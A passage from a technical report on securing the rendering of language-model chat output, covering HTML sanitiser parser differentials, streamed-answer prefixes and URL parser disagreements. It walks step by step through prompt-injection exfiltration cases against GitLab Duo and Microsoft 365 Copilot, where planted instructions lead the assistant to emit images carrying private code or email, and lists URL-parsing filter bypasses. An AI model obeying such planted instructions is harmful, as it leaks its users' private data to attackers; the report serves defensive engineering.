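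Klein and Johns conclude that no sanitiser on a server can be both accurate and secure, because it lacks information about the browser and about where in the page its output will go. Even perfect knowledge of the specification would not be enough, because browsers can depart from it. In its fragment mode, Firefox ran scripts from fewer fragments than Chromium (497,941 against 668,897) because its fragment parser departed from the specification in handling embedded SVG and MathML. The researchers reported this to Mozilla, which had not resolved it when the paper came out. Browsers also change how they parse HTML. Apple's notes for the Safari 27.3 beta of November 2026, collected in Releasebot's *Safari Updates & Release Notes* (2026), list several corrections to how Safari parses fragments, some inside SVG and MathML. A sanitiser on a server may therefore have to match both the old and new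 behaviour until users have updated.

The conclusion is less discouraging for chat products. They usually control the renderer and need few kinds of element, so they can accept a strict sanitiser that damages unusual HTML. A website that has to preserve whatever its users paste in has less freedom to do this.

### What maintainers fixed

When the paper appeared, 12 of the 16 bypasses had been fixed or had a published vulnerability number. Maintainers had acknowledged three more but had not yet acknowledged the last one. The maintainers of rgrove/sanitize added several protections, including one that always encodes text.

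The flaw in DOMPurify's default configuration came from jsdom, a separate library that supplies the HTML parser when DOMPurify runs on a server. Version 20 of jsdom had already fixed it, but updating DOMPurify does not update jsdom, so each project had to update jsdom separately. Klein and Johns found DOMPurify running with a vulnerable version of jsdom in projects from Mozilla and Grafana Labs, which then fixed the problem.

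Other sanitisers also inherited faults from their parsers. Sonar's *Sanitize Client-Side* traces a series of apparently unrelated bypasses in most PHP sanitisers to the parsing algorithm these sanitisers used. Nobody maintains the Caja code any longer, so Klein and Johns could only contact the projects that used it, and an Adobe project switched to another sanitiser. In 2023 the maintainer of Bleach, a popular Python sanitiser, deprecated it because it depended on an unmaintained HTML parser. Developers choosing a sanitiser should check that both it and its parser are maintained.

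### Sanitising inside the browser

DOMPurify runs mainly in the browser and uses the browser's own parser, so it handles HTML with the same quirks as the page, and its parser updates with the browser. This removes most of the guesswork involved in sanitising HTML on a server, but the browser still parses the HTML twice.

*Why the Sanitizer API is just setHTML()* (Braun, 2025) explains how a browser can read HTML differently after DOMPurify has cleaned it. DOMPurify parses the text without regard to where it will go in the page, cleans the resulting tree and converts it back to text. The application then inserts that text into an element, and the browser parses it again under that element's rules. If those rules differ from the ones used in the first parse, the second tree may differ too, even though the same parser built both.

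A DOMPurify flaw published in 2026 shows how this can happen. Fluid Attacks' *DOMPurify mXSS via Re-Contextualization* credits its discovery to Camilo Vera and Cristian Vargas. DOMPurify's output was safe in an ordinary part of a page, such as a paragraph or table cell, but an application could place it inside an element whose content browsers parse as raw text, where some of it could turn back into active markup. DOMPurify used a regular expression to guard against this, but the expression omitted five of the elements concerned, according to *CVE-2026-0540* (2026), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The flaw affected versions 3.1.3 to 3.3.1 and some releases in the older 2.5 series, and version 3.3.2 fixed it. INCIBE rates its severity as medium.

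INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65914* (2026), a second entry published in July, seems to describe the same flaw and lists every version before 3.3.2 as affected. Debian's *CVE-2026-65914* therefore marks the DOMPurify 2.4.1 package in one of its releases as vulnerable, although the ranges in the March entry exclude that version. Debian's copy may be vulnerable, or the second entry may be too broad, but in either case fixing a library does not update the copies that other people distribute.

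DOMPurify can also return a tree instead of text, which lets an application avoid the second parse. Docker's *CVE-2026-41239* describes a flaw in this option. DOMPurify has a setting that removes template expressions, pieces of code that some web frameworks evaluate when they find them in a page. The setting worked when DOMPurify returned text but failed when it returned a tree, because a cleaning step was missing, not because HTML parsers disagreed.

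The HTML Sanitizer API builds sanitising into the browser. Here is how a page would display an answer with DOMPurify and then with the new method:

```
answer.innerHTML = DOMPurify.sanitize(html);

answer.setHTML(html);
```

With `setHTML()`, the browser parses the text once, under the rules for the element that will hold it. MDN's *Element* gives the example of a table column outside a table, which the browser drops because it is not valid there. The browser then removes what the policy does not permit and puts the cleaned tree straight into the page. The method returns nothing. Braun, who helped write the specification, explains that he originally wanted a method that returned clean text, but the designers could not have stopped an application from inserting that text in the wrong place.

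Schuster and Braun's *Intent to ship* (2025) announced in December 2025 that Firefox would turn on the Sanitizer API in version 148. Firefox already passed all but one of the shared browser tests for it. Version 148 was released on February 24, 2026, and Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML* describes it as the first browser to ship the standardised API. web.dev's *Safe DOM manipulation with the Sanitizer API* lists support in Chrome and Edge from version 146 and none in Safari. Apple's notes for the 27.3 beta do not list the API among the additions to HTML either. WebDX's *Sanitizer API* also marks Chrome as unsupported, but that entry is probably out of date, since OpenReplay's *HTML Sanitizer API Overview* (2026) agrees with web.dev about version 146.

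For now, a product with Safari users needs a fallback, and OpenReplay recommends DOMPurify. DOMPurify and the main sanitiser may keep different elements by default, so the product should give both an explicit allowlist.

### Why the sanitiser has to come after the renderer

An HTML sanitiser can only remove HTML that already exists. Suppose a developer sanitises the model's markdown first and renders it afterwards. The travel assistant's answer contains this line:

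```
![The lighthouse](https://images.example/coast/lighthouse.png)
```

The line has no tags in it, so the sanitiser parses it as plain text and returns it unchanged. The renderer then writes an image element:

```
<img src="https://images.example/coast/lighthouse.png" alt="The lighthouse">
```

The sanitiser never processes this element, so the browser loads the picture whatever the sanitiser's image policy is. Because the sanitiser *S* runs before the renderer *R* instead of after it, the browser acts on *B*(*R*(*S*(*s*))) instead of *B*(*S*(*R*(*s*))). This order gives much less protection than the correct one, even with the same sanitiser and settings.

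Sanitising first also damages harmless markdown. An HTML parser reads an autolink such as `<https://example.co/ferry>` as an unknown tag, so the sanitiser deletes it. Markdown marks a quotation with an angle bracket at the start of the line. A sanitiser that encodes this bracket turns the quotation into an ordinary paragraph, because CommonMark does not accept a character code in place of the bracket.

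Changing HTML after it has been sanitised can also make it unsafe again. Sonar's *mXSS Explained* calls this "desanitization" and warns that even a small change to the markup can make the browser parse it differently. Chat products may change an answer late to add links to sources, colour program code or typeset formulas. It is safer to make these changes before sanitising. A feature that has to run later can add elements directly to the page's DOM tree, which avoids editing text that the browser will parse again.

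### Images and links that the policy allows

A sanitiser that parses everything correctly can still leave a product open to URL exfiltration. Klein's slides show an image element with a script attached. The sanitiser removes the script and keeps the image with its address. This is correct for a program meant to prevent XSS, since an image cannot run code in the page, but the browser still requests the address.

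This is a policy gap, not a parser differential. In the notation used earlier, *F*(*s*) and *C*(*s*) agree, and *P* is true of both because it only forbids scripts. A developer can tell the two problems apart by checking the sanitiser's tree after cleaning. If the unwanted image is in that tree, the policy permitted it. If the image appears only in the browser's tree, the two programs parsed the text differently. Replacing the parser would help only in the second case.

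DOMPurify's default policy removes scripts and other active content but keeps ordinary links and images, whatever host they point to. Researchers used such an image to leak private source code from GitLab Duo, GitLab's AI assistant. The default makes sense for a website whose users post pictures in comments, because the commenter has no access to the reader's secrets. A language model often does have that access, so a developer who uses the default in a chat product is relying on a policy designed for a different threat.

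Klein and Johns did not measure this gap, because they counted only scripts that ran. A sanitiser with a perfect score in their tests could still let every image through.

The remedy is to change the policy. A product that needs no pictures can leave images off the allowlist. OpenReplay's sample configuration for the Sanitizer API permits only paragraphs, bold, emphasis and links. An answer cleaned this way loads no images, although a user can still click a link that contains private data. If the product needs images from its own servers, a list of element names isn't enough, because it permits either all images or none. DOMPurify lets an application supply a function that tests each attribute during cleaning, including the host in an image's address. A CSP can apply the same restriction when the browser is about to request the image.

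## Output that is displayed before it has been checked

A filter can check an answer too late when a chat product streams its answers, displaying the text as the model writes it. The browser then parses many unfinished versions of the answer, and some may contain links or images that the finished answer does not.

### Parsing an unfinished answer

A streamed answer reaches the browser or phone app in chunks, often only a word or two long. A chunk can begin or end in the middle of a link, so an app cannot run a markdown parser on each chunk separately, as Chrome for Developers' *How LLMs stream responses* points out. It has to parse the new chunk together with the text before it. The simplest way is to parse the entire text again at every update, as TanStack's *AI Streaming*, the guide to a markdown library for web apps, describes. Other parsers save their position and continue from there.

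Either way, the parser treats the text so far as a complete document. This text is a prefix of the finished answer, and its structure can differ from that of the finished answer. Suppose a coding assistant explains how to write a link in markdown. The app might display these three prefixes, one after another:

```
Write `[timetable](https://example.co/fer

Write `[timetable](https://example.co/ferry)

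Write `[timetable](https://example.co/ferry)` in the file.
```

A CommonMark parser reads the first prefix as plain text, because the link has no closing bracket. In the second, the link is complete but the backtick is still unclosed, so the parser treats it as an ordinary character and the page shows a working link. In the third, the new backtick turns everything between the two backticks into code, and the link disappears. If the assistant had been explaining how to insert a picture, the browser would have tried to load a picture that the finished answer does not contain.

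A reference-style link such as `[timetable][ferry]` is displayed as plain text until the definition of `ferry` arrives. The parser then turns it into a link, in a part of the answer that the user has already read. A filter that checks only the newest chunk would miss this change. The definition is also valid before its full address has arrived, so the link may briefly lead to a truncated address.

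Longer pieces of code usually stand between fences, which are lines that begin with three or more backticks or tildes. In MacFarlane's specification, a block with no closing fence runs to the end of the document. This suits streaming because the parser treats everything after the opening line as code from the start. GitLab's *feat(DuoChat): Add default markdown renderer for streaming messages* describes what can happen without this rule. A chat window displays a comment in an unfinished code block as a large heading because the comment begins with a hash sign. GitLab addressed this with a renderer that follows CommonMark.

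Even the start of an answer can change after it is displayed. Some markdown dialects allow a block of metadata, known as front matter, at the top of a document. TanStack recommends turning this feature off for AI answers because the line that closes the block would turn text already on the screen into metadata.

### What every prefix has to satisfy

Most of these changes only make the page flicker. An image is more serious because the browser requests it immediately. WHATWG's *Living Standard*, the specification browser makers follow for HTML, has browsers fetch an image by default as soon as a program creates the image element or sets its address. Chromium's *blink*, a note on a change to Chrome's engine, cites this behaviour as the reason to exclude images from a faster method of parsing HTML. If a filter later deletes the element, the browser may abandon the download, but the server has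 probably already received the address and any private data in it.

In the notation used earlier, let *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ be the prefixes that the app displays, with *s*ₙ as the finished answer. For a rule about image hosts, π(*C*(*s*ₖ)) is the set of hosts in the *k*-th prefix. The browser contacts every host in

π(*C*(*s*₁)) ∪ π(*C*(*s*₂)) ∪ … ∪ π(*C*(*s*ₙ)),

whereas a filter that runs at the end examines only π(*F*(*s*ₙ)). The two sets can differ even if the filter and the browser use identical parsers. A streaming product is therefore safe only if

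*P*(*C*(*s*ₖ)) is true for every *k* from 1 to *n*.

Every prefix that the app displays must already satisfy the policy. To meet this condition, the filter only has to check what the app is about to display, without predicting the rest of the answer.

The same answer can be split into chunks differently on each run, so a dangerous prefix that the app never displayed in testing may later be shown to a user. A thorough test cuts the answer after every character. TanStack tests its library this way, on samples that include links, code, raw HTML and URLs that would run a script, though it does so to confirm that the library's two output formats have the same structure.

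### GitLab Duo

GitLab is a site where developers store and review code. Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft* describes how the image leak from GitLab's assistant, Duo, happened:

1. The attacker planted instructions in a public project, for example in a proposed change to its code.
2. A user asked Duo about that project. Duo could read everything the user could, and it followed the instructions.
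3. Duo began an answer that contained an HTML image element, with private code in the image's address.
4. The chat window rendered the answer line by line as it arrived, and treated the element as active HTML.
5. DOMPurify cleaned the HTML but kept the image, as its default policy allows.
6. The browser requested the image, which delivered the code to the attacker's server.

The researchers had noticed the formatting of a word change while an answer was arriving. They inferred that Duo was turning markdown into HTML before the full structure of the response was available. An HTML tag that arrived before a code block opened, or outside one, could then become active. GitLab's description of the chat window supports the inference. The browser rendered the text during streaming, then replaced it with HTML that GitLab's server had rendered from the finished answer.

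Early rendering explains how the HTML became active, but it probably wasn't the only cause of the leak, because DOMPurify ran before the request and still let the image through. Waiting for the full answer would have helped only if the server's renderer, or a code block around the element, had made the HTML harmless.

According to Legit Security, the patch stops Duo from rendering elements such as images and forms if they point to hosts outside gitlab.com. GitLab's *fix* has the chat window now sanitise links before it renders them. This check covers every prefix of the output because it applies to each link or image when it first appears, regardless of what the model writes next. The fix exempts links to GitLab's documentation site, the customer's own GitLab server and, for the time being, gitlab.com itself.

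Legit Security reported the problem on February 12, 2025. GitLab (2025) released the change on April 7, in version 8.12.0 of Duo's interface package, and Legit Security published its findings on May 22. GitLab also treated the prompt injection as a security issue and told the researchers that it had fixed it.

Duo's chat window and the main GitLab application continued to render markdown differently. In a later issue, GitLab notes that most of its own markdown extensions, including diagrams and links to users, do not display properly in the chat. These differences are more a nuisance than a danger, but they mean that testing one renderer does not cover the other.

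AnythingLLM, a program for asking a language model about one's own documents, had a more direct version of the problem. *CVE-2026-32626 Detail*, a March 2026 entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes two components that displayed the same messages. The component for saved messages ran DOMPurify, but the one for streaming answers did not. The image renderer also failed to escape the image's description, so a script could run while an answer was streaming. The desktop program's insecure settings then let the script take control of the computer. A developer who tested only saved conversations would have missed the flaw. It affected version 1.11.1 and earlier, and the entry links to a patch.

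### SearchLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot did have a step that made HTML harmless, but the step ran only after the answer was complete. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) shows how this let an attacker steal data from Copilot's Enterprise Search, which searches a company's emails, meetings and files. The events happened in this order:

1. The user clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft page. The link contained text that Copilot treated as a request from the user.
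2. Copilot searched the user's mailbox and began to stream an answer. The answer included an HTML image element with part of an email in its address.
3. The browser created the image element and sent the request.
4. Copilot finished the answer.
5. Microsoft's guardrail wrapped the output in a code element, and the browser then displayed the HTML as text.

The page's CSP did not prevent the request because it went to a permitted Microsoft host that acted as a relay.

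The page contained no active image once the answer was finished, so anyone who inspected it then would have concluded that the guardrail worked. In the notation above, *P*(*C*(*s*ₙ)) was true for the finished answer, but *P*(*C*(*s*ₖ)) was false for an earlier prefix.

Varonis calls this a race condition, a flaw in which the outcome depends on which of two events happens first. But the order here was hardly a matter of chance, because the guardrail could not start until Copilot had finished writing. An image near the beginning of a long answer could be rendered perhaps several seconds before the check began, so a faster guardrail would not have helped. Varonis recommends sanitising output as it is rendered instead of afterwards.

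Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the June 4 advisory, lists the flaw as CVE-2026-42824 and classifies it as command injection, which fits the first step of the attack better than the late check. Microsoft rated the flaw critical but scored its severity at only 6.5 out of 10, and the National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, according to The Hacker News. Microsoft recorded no attacks and fixed the flaw on its own servers before publishing the advisory, so customers had nothing to install. It has not explained which step the fix changed. It may have moved the guardrail, closed the relay, or stopped Copilot from following text in a link, any of which would have broken this attack chain.

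### Ways to check a streamed answer

The simplest way to meet the prefix condition is not to stream. The other methods show text earlier, but the page may flicker as it changes.

| Method | Delay | Flicker |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the finished answer | The full time the model takes to write | None |
| Stream plain text and format it at the end | None | One large change |
| Show each element as plain text until it closes | None | Many small changes |
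| Hold back text that could be part of a link or other element | Until the element is complete or ruled out | Little |
| Sanitise each update before displaying it | Processing time only | Depends on the renderer |

Waiting for the full output before displaying it is reasonable when the output is short. In guidance for web developers, Nalpas (2026) suggests this for tasks such as writing an image description. But a user who asked for a long report would have to look at an empty screen until it was finished.

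If the app shows an unfinished answer as plain text, and inserts the characters as text rather than HTML, no links or images are rendered. The user sees asterisks and brackets until the answer is complete, and then the layout of the whole page changes.

Some libraries make this change one element at a time. Markstream, a renderer for streamed markdown, keeps unfinished code blocks and formulas as plain text until they close, and can display all HTML as text. Changing one element at a time makes the output easier to read, but doesn't satisfy the policy by itself. In the backtick example, the link closed before the code around it did, so a renderer that waits only for the link's last bracket would still briefly show a working link. The product also has to check the address of each link or image when that element closes.

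Shopify describes the fourth method, which it developed for its assistant Sidekick. A small program reads the answer one character at a time and, when it reaches an opening square bracket, holds back the characters that follow. If they form a complete link, the program releases the link all at once. If an unexpected character rules out a link, it releases them as ordinary text. The user waits only as long as the model takes to write the link. Shopify wanted to stop fragments of markdown from appearing briefly on the screen, but a filter could use the same pause to check the link's address.

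As a security measure, this has the same weakness as any second parser. Shopify's sample program handles only inline links, and its engineers considered writing a parser by hand for all of markdown a "huge undertaking". If the program releases something as ordinary text that the renderer reads as a link, the product has the same kind of parser differential that defeated Copilot's redaction step in EchoLeak.

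How long a filter has to hold text back depends on the notation. It can recognize a code fence once the fence's first line has ended, but it may have to wait until the end of the paragraph to determine whether a backtick starts a code span. A word in square brackets could become a reference-style link if a matching definition appears anywhere later in the answer, so holding back every such word could delay most of the text. It is more practical to release the word and hold back the definition until its line is complete and the filter has approved the address. A product could also turn off reference-style links, since they look the same as inline links on the finished page.

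The last method allows any notation. Nalpas recommends sanitising all the text received so far at each update, because an attacker's code could be split between two chunks that each look harmless. Her sample program builds the formatted answer off-screen, sanitises it, and copies the clean version into the page.

A browser can load an answer's images even while the answer is being built off-screen. Under WHATWG's rules, the browser delays the request if the image belongs to an inactive document, but the image's visibility doesn't matter. If the markdown parser creates the image in the page's own document, the request can go out before the sanitiser runs. The parser should work in an inactive document or check each address before assigning it to an image. The policy also has to restrict which hosts images can come from, since Nalpas's sample allowlist permits any host.

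Repeated parsing also takes time. If a 4,000-character answer arrives in 200 equal chunks, an app that parses from the beginning at every chunk parses about 400,000 characters in total. Willison (2024), in *Fast groq-hosted LLMs vs browser jank*, reported that one service had become fast enough for repeated parsing to slow down browsers. The developer Taras Glek solved the problem by updating the page no more often than the screen could refresh. Fewer updates leave fewer prefixes to check, but the app still has to check each one it displays.

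Browsers may take over part of this work. Chrome for Developers' *Declarative partial updates* (2026) describes `streamHTML()`, a counterpart to `setHTML()` that accepts HTML in pieces and sanitises it as it arrives. In September 2026 it was available in Chrome only behind an experimental setting, with a launch planned for version 155, and neither Firefox nor Safari supported it. Chrome's substitute for other browsers inserts the HTML only after all the pieces have arrived, so users of those browsers would lose the benefit of streaming. `streamHTML()` also takes HTML, not markdown, so the product would still need a markdown renderer that can handle unfinished text.

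## Web addresses whose host two parsers read differently

Even after a filter finds every link and image in an answer, it must identify the same host for each address as the program that makes the request. The two almost always agree on ordinary addresses. Most disagreements involve malformed addresses, which browsers and HTTP clients often accept and which planted instructions may cause a model to write.

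### Two standards for URLs

URLs have two current standards. The older one is RFC 3986, Berners-Lee's *URI Generic Syntax* (2005), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). It defines a grammar. The RFC calls the part of an address that contains the host the authority, and gives this rule for it:

```
authority = [ userinfo "@" ] host [ ":" port ]
```

The square brackets mark optional parts. The authority begins after the double slash and ends at the next slash, question mark or hash sign, or at the end of the address. Further rules list the characters each part may contain. They allow at most one @ sign in the authority and no backslash anywhere in the address.

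A grammar separates valid addresses from invalid ones, but it doesn't tell a program what to do with an invalid one. A strict parser would reject it. Many programs just split the address at the punctuation and never check the characters in between. RFC 3986 has an appendix with a regular expression for splitting well-formed addresses, and this fragment of it finds the authority:

```
//([^/?#]*)
```

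The fragment accepts any character except the three that end the authority, so it also splits addresses that the grammar forbids.

The other standard, which browsers follow, comes from WHATWG. It defines an algorithm that reads an address one character at a time and gives a definite result for any input, however malformed. A missing host or a port number that is too large makes parsing fail, but the parser continues after other errors, such as a backslash in place of a slash or userinfo in the address. In a discussion of the standard, Gu (2017) described backslashes as "accepted" but not "valid".

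Van Kesteren (2016), who edits the standard, explained that browsers handled slashes loosely before he wrote it, and that they are extremely hard to change. A single bug report is often enough to make browser developers leave such code alone, since hundreds of millions of people use it.

The IETF maintains that its URL standard, RFC 3986, is current, while WHATWG's stated aim is to make it obsolete with its own standard. In *dippy_gram*, a 2023 study of URL parsers written in Python, Kallus and Smith identify error handling as the main difference between the two standards. Many libraries try to be partly compatible with both, or with RFCs that the IETF has since replaced. Ajmani, Koishybayev and Kapravelos observe in *yoU aRe a Liar*, a 2022 comparison of parsers, that most browsers follow WHATWG, while other libraries and command-line tools follow the RFC. A chat product that filters addresses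 on a server and displays them in a browser may therefore use one parser of each kind.

Adopting a single standard would reduce these differences but not remove them all. In 2023 Safari rejected some addresses with a backslash after the host, although Chrome, Firefox and the JavaScript runtime Node.js accepted them (caruso, 2023, *URLParser should parse URLs including authority and a backslash after the host*). Safari's developers have since fixed this. WHATWG's standard also includes a grammar for people who write addresses, which has not always matched the standard's parsing algorithm. Van Kesteren (2026) proposed three corrections in July, partly because the grammar wrongly counted some addresses with a port but no host as valid.

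### Userinfo and the @ sign

Userinfo can mislead a reader even when an address is well formed. RFC 3986 warns about this with the following example:

```
ftp://cnn.example.com&story=breaking_news@10.0.0.1/top_story.htm
```

The authority is the part of the address between the double slash and the next slash. Everything before its only @ sign is userinfo, including the name that looks like a news site, and the host is `10.0.0.1`. A person reading from the left is likely to stop at `cnn.example.com`.

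A web address can mislead by placing a trusted name in the userinfo, the part before the @ sign and the real host. Berners-Lee describes this as an attack on the user's preconceptions about URLs, not on the software, but it can also get past a filter that searches only the start of the address for a trusted name. The RFC suggests that programs display userinfo in a different colour, and it deprecates putting passwords there. An assistant rarely needs userinfo in an ordinary link, so an output filter can reject any address that contains it with little loss.

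Unlike the RFC's example, an address with two @ signs has no correct reading, because the grammar doesn't permit it. A program that splits such an address has to choose which sign the host follows. In *A New Era of SSRF*, a 2017 conference talk, the security researcher Orange Tsai compared the download tool curl with eight parsing libraries. Curl took the host from after the first @ sign, while five of the libraries, including those of PHP, Go and Node.js, took it from after the last one. A program that checked an address with one of these five and then fetched it with curl could approve one host and contact another.

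The curl project quickly changed this behaviour, and Tsai lists the fix under version 7.54. He then reported a variation, which the project declined to fix, replying that curl does not verify that a URL is fully correct and "sort of assumes that you pass it correct input". That position is defensible for a download tool, but it means that whoever calls curl must reject malformed addresses.

### Where the host ends

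Parsers can also differ in which character they treat as the end of the authority. RFC 3986 says a hash sign ends it, but Tsai found that PHP's address parser could read past the hash sign and take the host from after a later @ sign. The program that fetched the address stopped at the hash sign, so it contacted a different host. PHP fixed this in version 7.0.13.

A similar disagreement let attackers bypass one of the first fixes to Log4j, a Java logging library. In December 2021 researchers disclosed that an attacker who could get a certain kind of text into a log could make the library perform a lookup that loaded code from a remote server. The fix restricted these lookups to an allowlist of hosts, which by default contained only the local machine. As the security company Claroty explains, the check used a Java class that ended the host at a hash sign. On some systems, mainly macOS, the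 code that performed the lookup treated the hash sign and the text after it as part of the host name. The check therefore approved the local machine while the lookup contacted a remote one. The bypass received its own vulnerability number, CVE-2021-45046.

Backslashes cause the best-known disagreement. For web addresses, the two standards give these sets of characters that end the authority:

*T*(RFC) = { `/`, `?`, `#` }

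*T*(WHATWG) = { `/`, `\`, `?`, `#` }

If a backslash comes before the first slash, question mark or # that would end the authority, a WHATWG parser treats the backslash as a slash and ends the authority there. A program that uses the RFC's regular expression continues past it. If an @ sign appears later in the authority, the program treats everything before the @ as userinfo, including the host that the WHATWG parser returns, and takes the host from after it. A strict RFC parser would return no host, because the address is invalid.

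When Ajmani and colleagues tested an address of this kind, Chrome, urllib3 and two JavaScript libraries took the host from before the backslash. Python's urllib, PHP, curl and another JavaScript library took it from after the @ sign.

Sonar found the same disagreement in mod_auth_openidc, a module that lets websites on the Apache web server use an outside login service. Before redirecting a browser to an address given in the request, for example after the user logs out, the module checks the address's host. The check used Apache's parser, which took the host from after the last @ sign, while browsers ended the host at the backslash. The flaw, CVE-2021-32786, let an attacker use a link to a trusted site to send someone to a different site.

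Moving to a WHATWG parser would have required significant changes to the module. Its maintainers instead had the check replace every backslash with a slash before parsing, so that it ended the host where browsers do. The patch doesn't address any other differences between the two parsers. The maintainers acknowledged Sonar's reports and fixed the reported problems in less than 24 hours.

Sonar also looked at the parsers that come with popular programming languages. Ruby's and Go's parsers returned an error for the ambiguous address, which Sonar considers safer than guessing.

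### Slashes, schemes and control characters

The grammar in RFC 3986 has exactly two slashes before the authority. A third slash ends the authority immediately and leaves the host empty, which is invalid for web addresses under the RFC. A program that doesn't check for this may return an empty host and treat the intended host as part of the path. A WHATWG parser skips the extra slashes and finds the intended host.

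In *undue base url influence*, van Kesteren (2024) does not mind that a URL written with a hundred slashes gives the same result, because the parser normalises them away. This is reasonable if every program involved uses a WHATWG parser. A filter with a different parser may find no host to check and so allow the URL.

For certain malformed addresses, the result of parsing depends on whether the parser also has a base URL, and on that URL's type. The base URL is usually the address of the current page, which a browser uses to complete links that give only a path. A filter that parses an address without the base URL can get a different result from the browser, even if both follow the WHATWG URL standard exactly. To match the browser, the filter also needs the address of the page that will display the link.

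Leaving out the scheme causes a different problem. Ajmani and colleagues tested this address:

```
www.php.net:80/index.php?test=1
```

Most people would read an address beginning `www.php.net:80` as having the host `www.php.net` and the port `80`, and the parsers in urllib3, PHP and curl did the same. Four other parsers took `www.php.net` as the scheme and found no host. The grammar supports the second reading, since a scheme may contain full stops and the address has no double slash to introduce an authority.

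The eight parsers handled control characters inside a host, such as tabs and line breaks, in five different ways. Some kept the character, some dropped it and some encoded it. PHP replaced it with an underscore, and curl rejected the address. Dropping the character can join the text on either side into a new name, so if the HTTP client drops it and the filter keeps it, the filter may check a different name from the one the client looks up.

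### Percent-encoding and international names

Percent-encoding writes a character as a percent sign followed by two hexadecimal digits. It lets an address contain characters that would otherwise act as punctuation. For example, `%2F` stands for a slash:

```
https://images.example/coast%2Flighthouse.png
```

The path here has one segment, whose name contains an encoded slash. A program that mistakenly decodes the address before splitting it gets two segments, `coast` and `lighthouse.png`. The same mistake in the authority can change where the program ends the host.

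RFC 3986 requires programs to split an address into its parts before decoding anything, and recommends applying security checks to the decoded data. Tsai found that some libraries decode an address twice, and the second pass can turn text that was still encoded after the first into punctuation.

A host can contain percent-encoding, which the RFC intends for letters outside the basic Latin alphabet. If the filter checks the encoded text against its list but the HTTP client decodes it before looking up the name, they use different spellings of the same host. A filter with an allowlist will then probably refuse a harmless link, while one with a denylist may let a forbidden host through.

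International domain names add another conversion, because the domain name system uses a limited set of characters and a program has to convert other letters before it looks up a name. The rules for this conversion have changed. Tsai gives the example of the German letter ß, which becomes "ss" under the 2003 rules but remains a separate letter with its own encoded form under the 2008 rules. The same address can lead to two domains with different owners, depending on which rules the program follows. Tsai found filters and HTTP clients that differed in this way.

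### Surveys of URL parsers

Tsai examined ten HTTP libraries and tools in several programming languages for six kinds of weakness in how they handled hosts, ports, paths and line breaks, and found at least two kinds in each. He then used these results to bypass protections in WordPress and the forum program MyBB. Both programs used three separate components to parse an address, look up its host and make the request, and he found inputs that these components treated differently.

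Claroty and Snyk examined 16 parsers in 2022 and sorted the disagreements into five categories:

| Category | What the address contains |
|---|---|
| Scheme confusion | A missing or malformed scheme |
| Slash confusion | An irregular number of slashes |
| Backslash confusion | Backslashes |
| URL-encoded data confusion | Percent-encoded characters |
| Scheme mixup | A scheme whose special rules the parser does not know |

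The two companies found eight vulnerabilities in web applications and libraries, four of them in extensions for the Python web framework Flask. Most allowed open redirects, in which a trusted site forwards a visitor to an address the attacker chose. Developers patched all eight except those in unsupported Flask packages. Attackers could exploit at least one of the Flask flaws only if the site had changed or replaced the framework's usual server component, which corrected the redirect address by default.

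Ajmani and colleagues automated the comparison. They assumed that popular parsers already had thorough tests, so they modified eight parsers' test suites to record the addresses each test used, which yielded 1,445 addresses. Their framework then ran each parser on the other parsers' addresses and found 4,262 inconsistencies. Of these, 56% affected the scheme, host or port, which browsers use to decide whether two pages belong to the same site.

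The total is hard to interpret as a measure of danger because test suites contain many deliberately awkward addresses, and 497 of these came from a single library that implements WHATWG's standard. The total also includes cases where one parser rejected an address and another accepted it, although rejection is often the safe outcome. The 56% is more informative because it shows that disagreements often affect the parts that security rules depend on.

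Kallus and Smith wrote a program that searches for new disagreements. It is a differential fuzzer, which generates inputs and looks for any that make similar programs behave differently. It works as follows:

1. It starts with 200 URLs from the test suite of WebKit, Safari's engine.
2. It runs every parser on each URL and records which parts of the parser's code ran.
3. It discards a URL if the combined record matches an earlier one, since that URL probably won't reveal anything new.
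4. It reports a URL if some parsers accept it and others reject it, or if they all accept it but return different parts.
5. If the parsers agree, it alters the URL and tries it again in the next round. It may insert, delete or replace a byte, or replace one part with another that fits the RFC's grammar.

The researchers tested six Python parsers and reported numerous bugs. By publication, maintainers had patched two in Python's standard library, one in urllib3 and one in the rfc3986 library, and many other reports were still under review. Several parsers converted the port with Python's `int()` function, which also accepts spaces, plus signs and underscores. The researchers gave no total for distinct bugs because they could not yet tell automatically when two reported URLs had the same underlying cause.

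The fuzzer also rediscovered the parsers' disagreement over backslashes. The table shows what each parser read as the host when an address had a backslash and an @ sign between two names.

| Parser | Where it is used | Host |
|---|---|---|
| urllib | Python's standard library | After the @ sign |
| yarl | aiohttp, an HTTP client | After the @ sign |
| Hyperlink | Twisted, a networking framework | After the @ sign |
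| furl | On its own | After the @ sign |
| rfc3986 | HTTPX, an HTTP client | Before the backslash |
| urllib3 | Requests, an HTTP client | Before the backslash |

A comparison like this cannot reveal errors that all the parsers share. For example, all six accepted a vertical bar in a host, although both standards forbid it.

A developer can check a particular filter with a much simpler test. Sonar inserted random bytes between a permitted domain and a forbidden one, parsed the result with two libraries and looked for cases where they returned different hosts. Sonar found the backslash problem within seconds, and says that looping over every pair of bytes would have been enough.

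Maintainers have fixed many bugs since these surveys, but the two standards remain separate. Leitschuh (2023) opened a discussion on WHATWG's issue tracker to collect security flaws caused by URL parsing differences, hoping the group would learn from them. The curl project lists differences between the standards in daniel.haxx.se's *URL Interop*, which warns that some entries may be out of date because both WHATWG's document and the software keep changing. The backslash disagreement in the table still caused two vulnerabilities in one program in 2026.

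### vLLM

vLLM is an open-source program that runs language models on a server. Some of these models accept images, audio and video, and a user of the server's API can supply a web address instead of a file. vLLM then downloads the file from that address. The addresses in this case come from API users, not from a model, so vLLM's check is not an output filter. But it has the same structure as a guard on a model's fetching tool.

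Until late 2025, vLLM did not restrict which hosts a user could name. OSV's *GHSA-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4* (2025), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes this as an SSRF flaw. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2011* (2026), vLLM fixed it by adding an option for server operators to list the permitted hosts. The option is off by default, and vLLM's source code accepts every host if the list is empty. The two later flaws therefore affected servers whose operators had used the option.

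The check parsed the address with urllib, from Python's standard library, and compared the host with the list. If the host was on the list, vLLM passed the original address to either Requests, a synchronous HTTP client that makes the calling code wait for the download, or aiohttp, an asynchronous one that lets the code do other work in the meantime.

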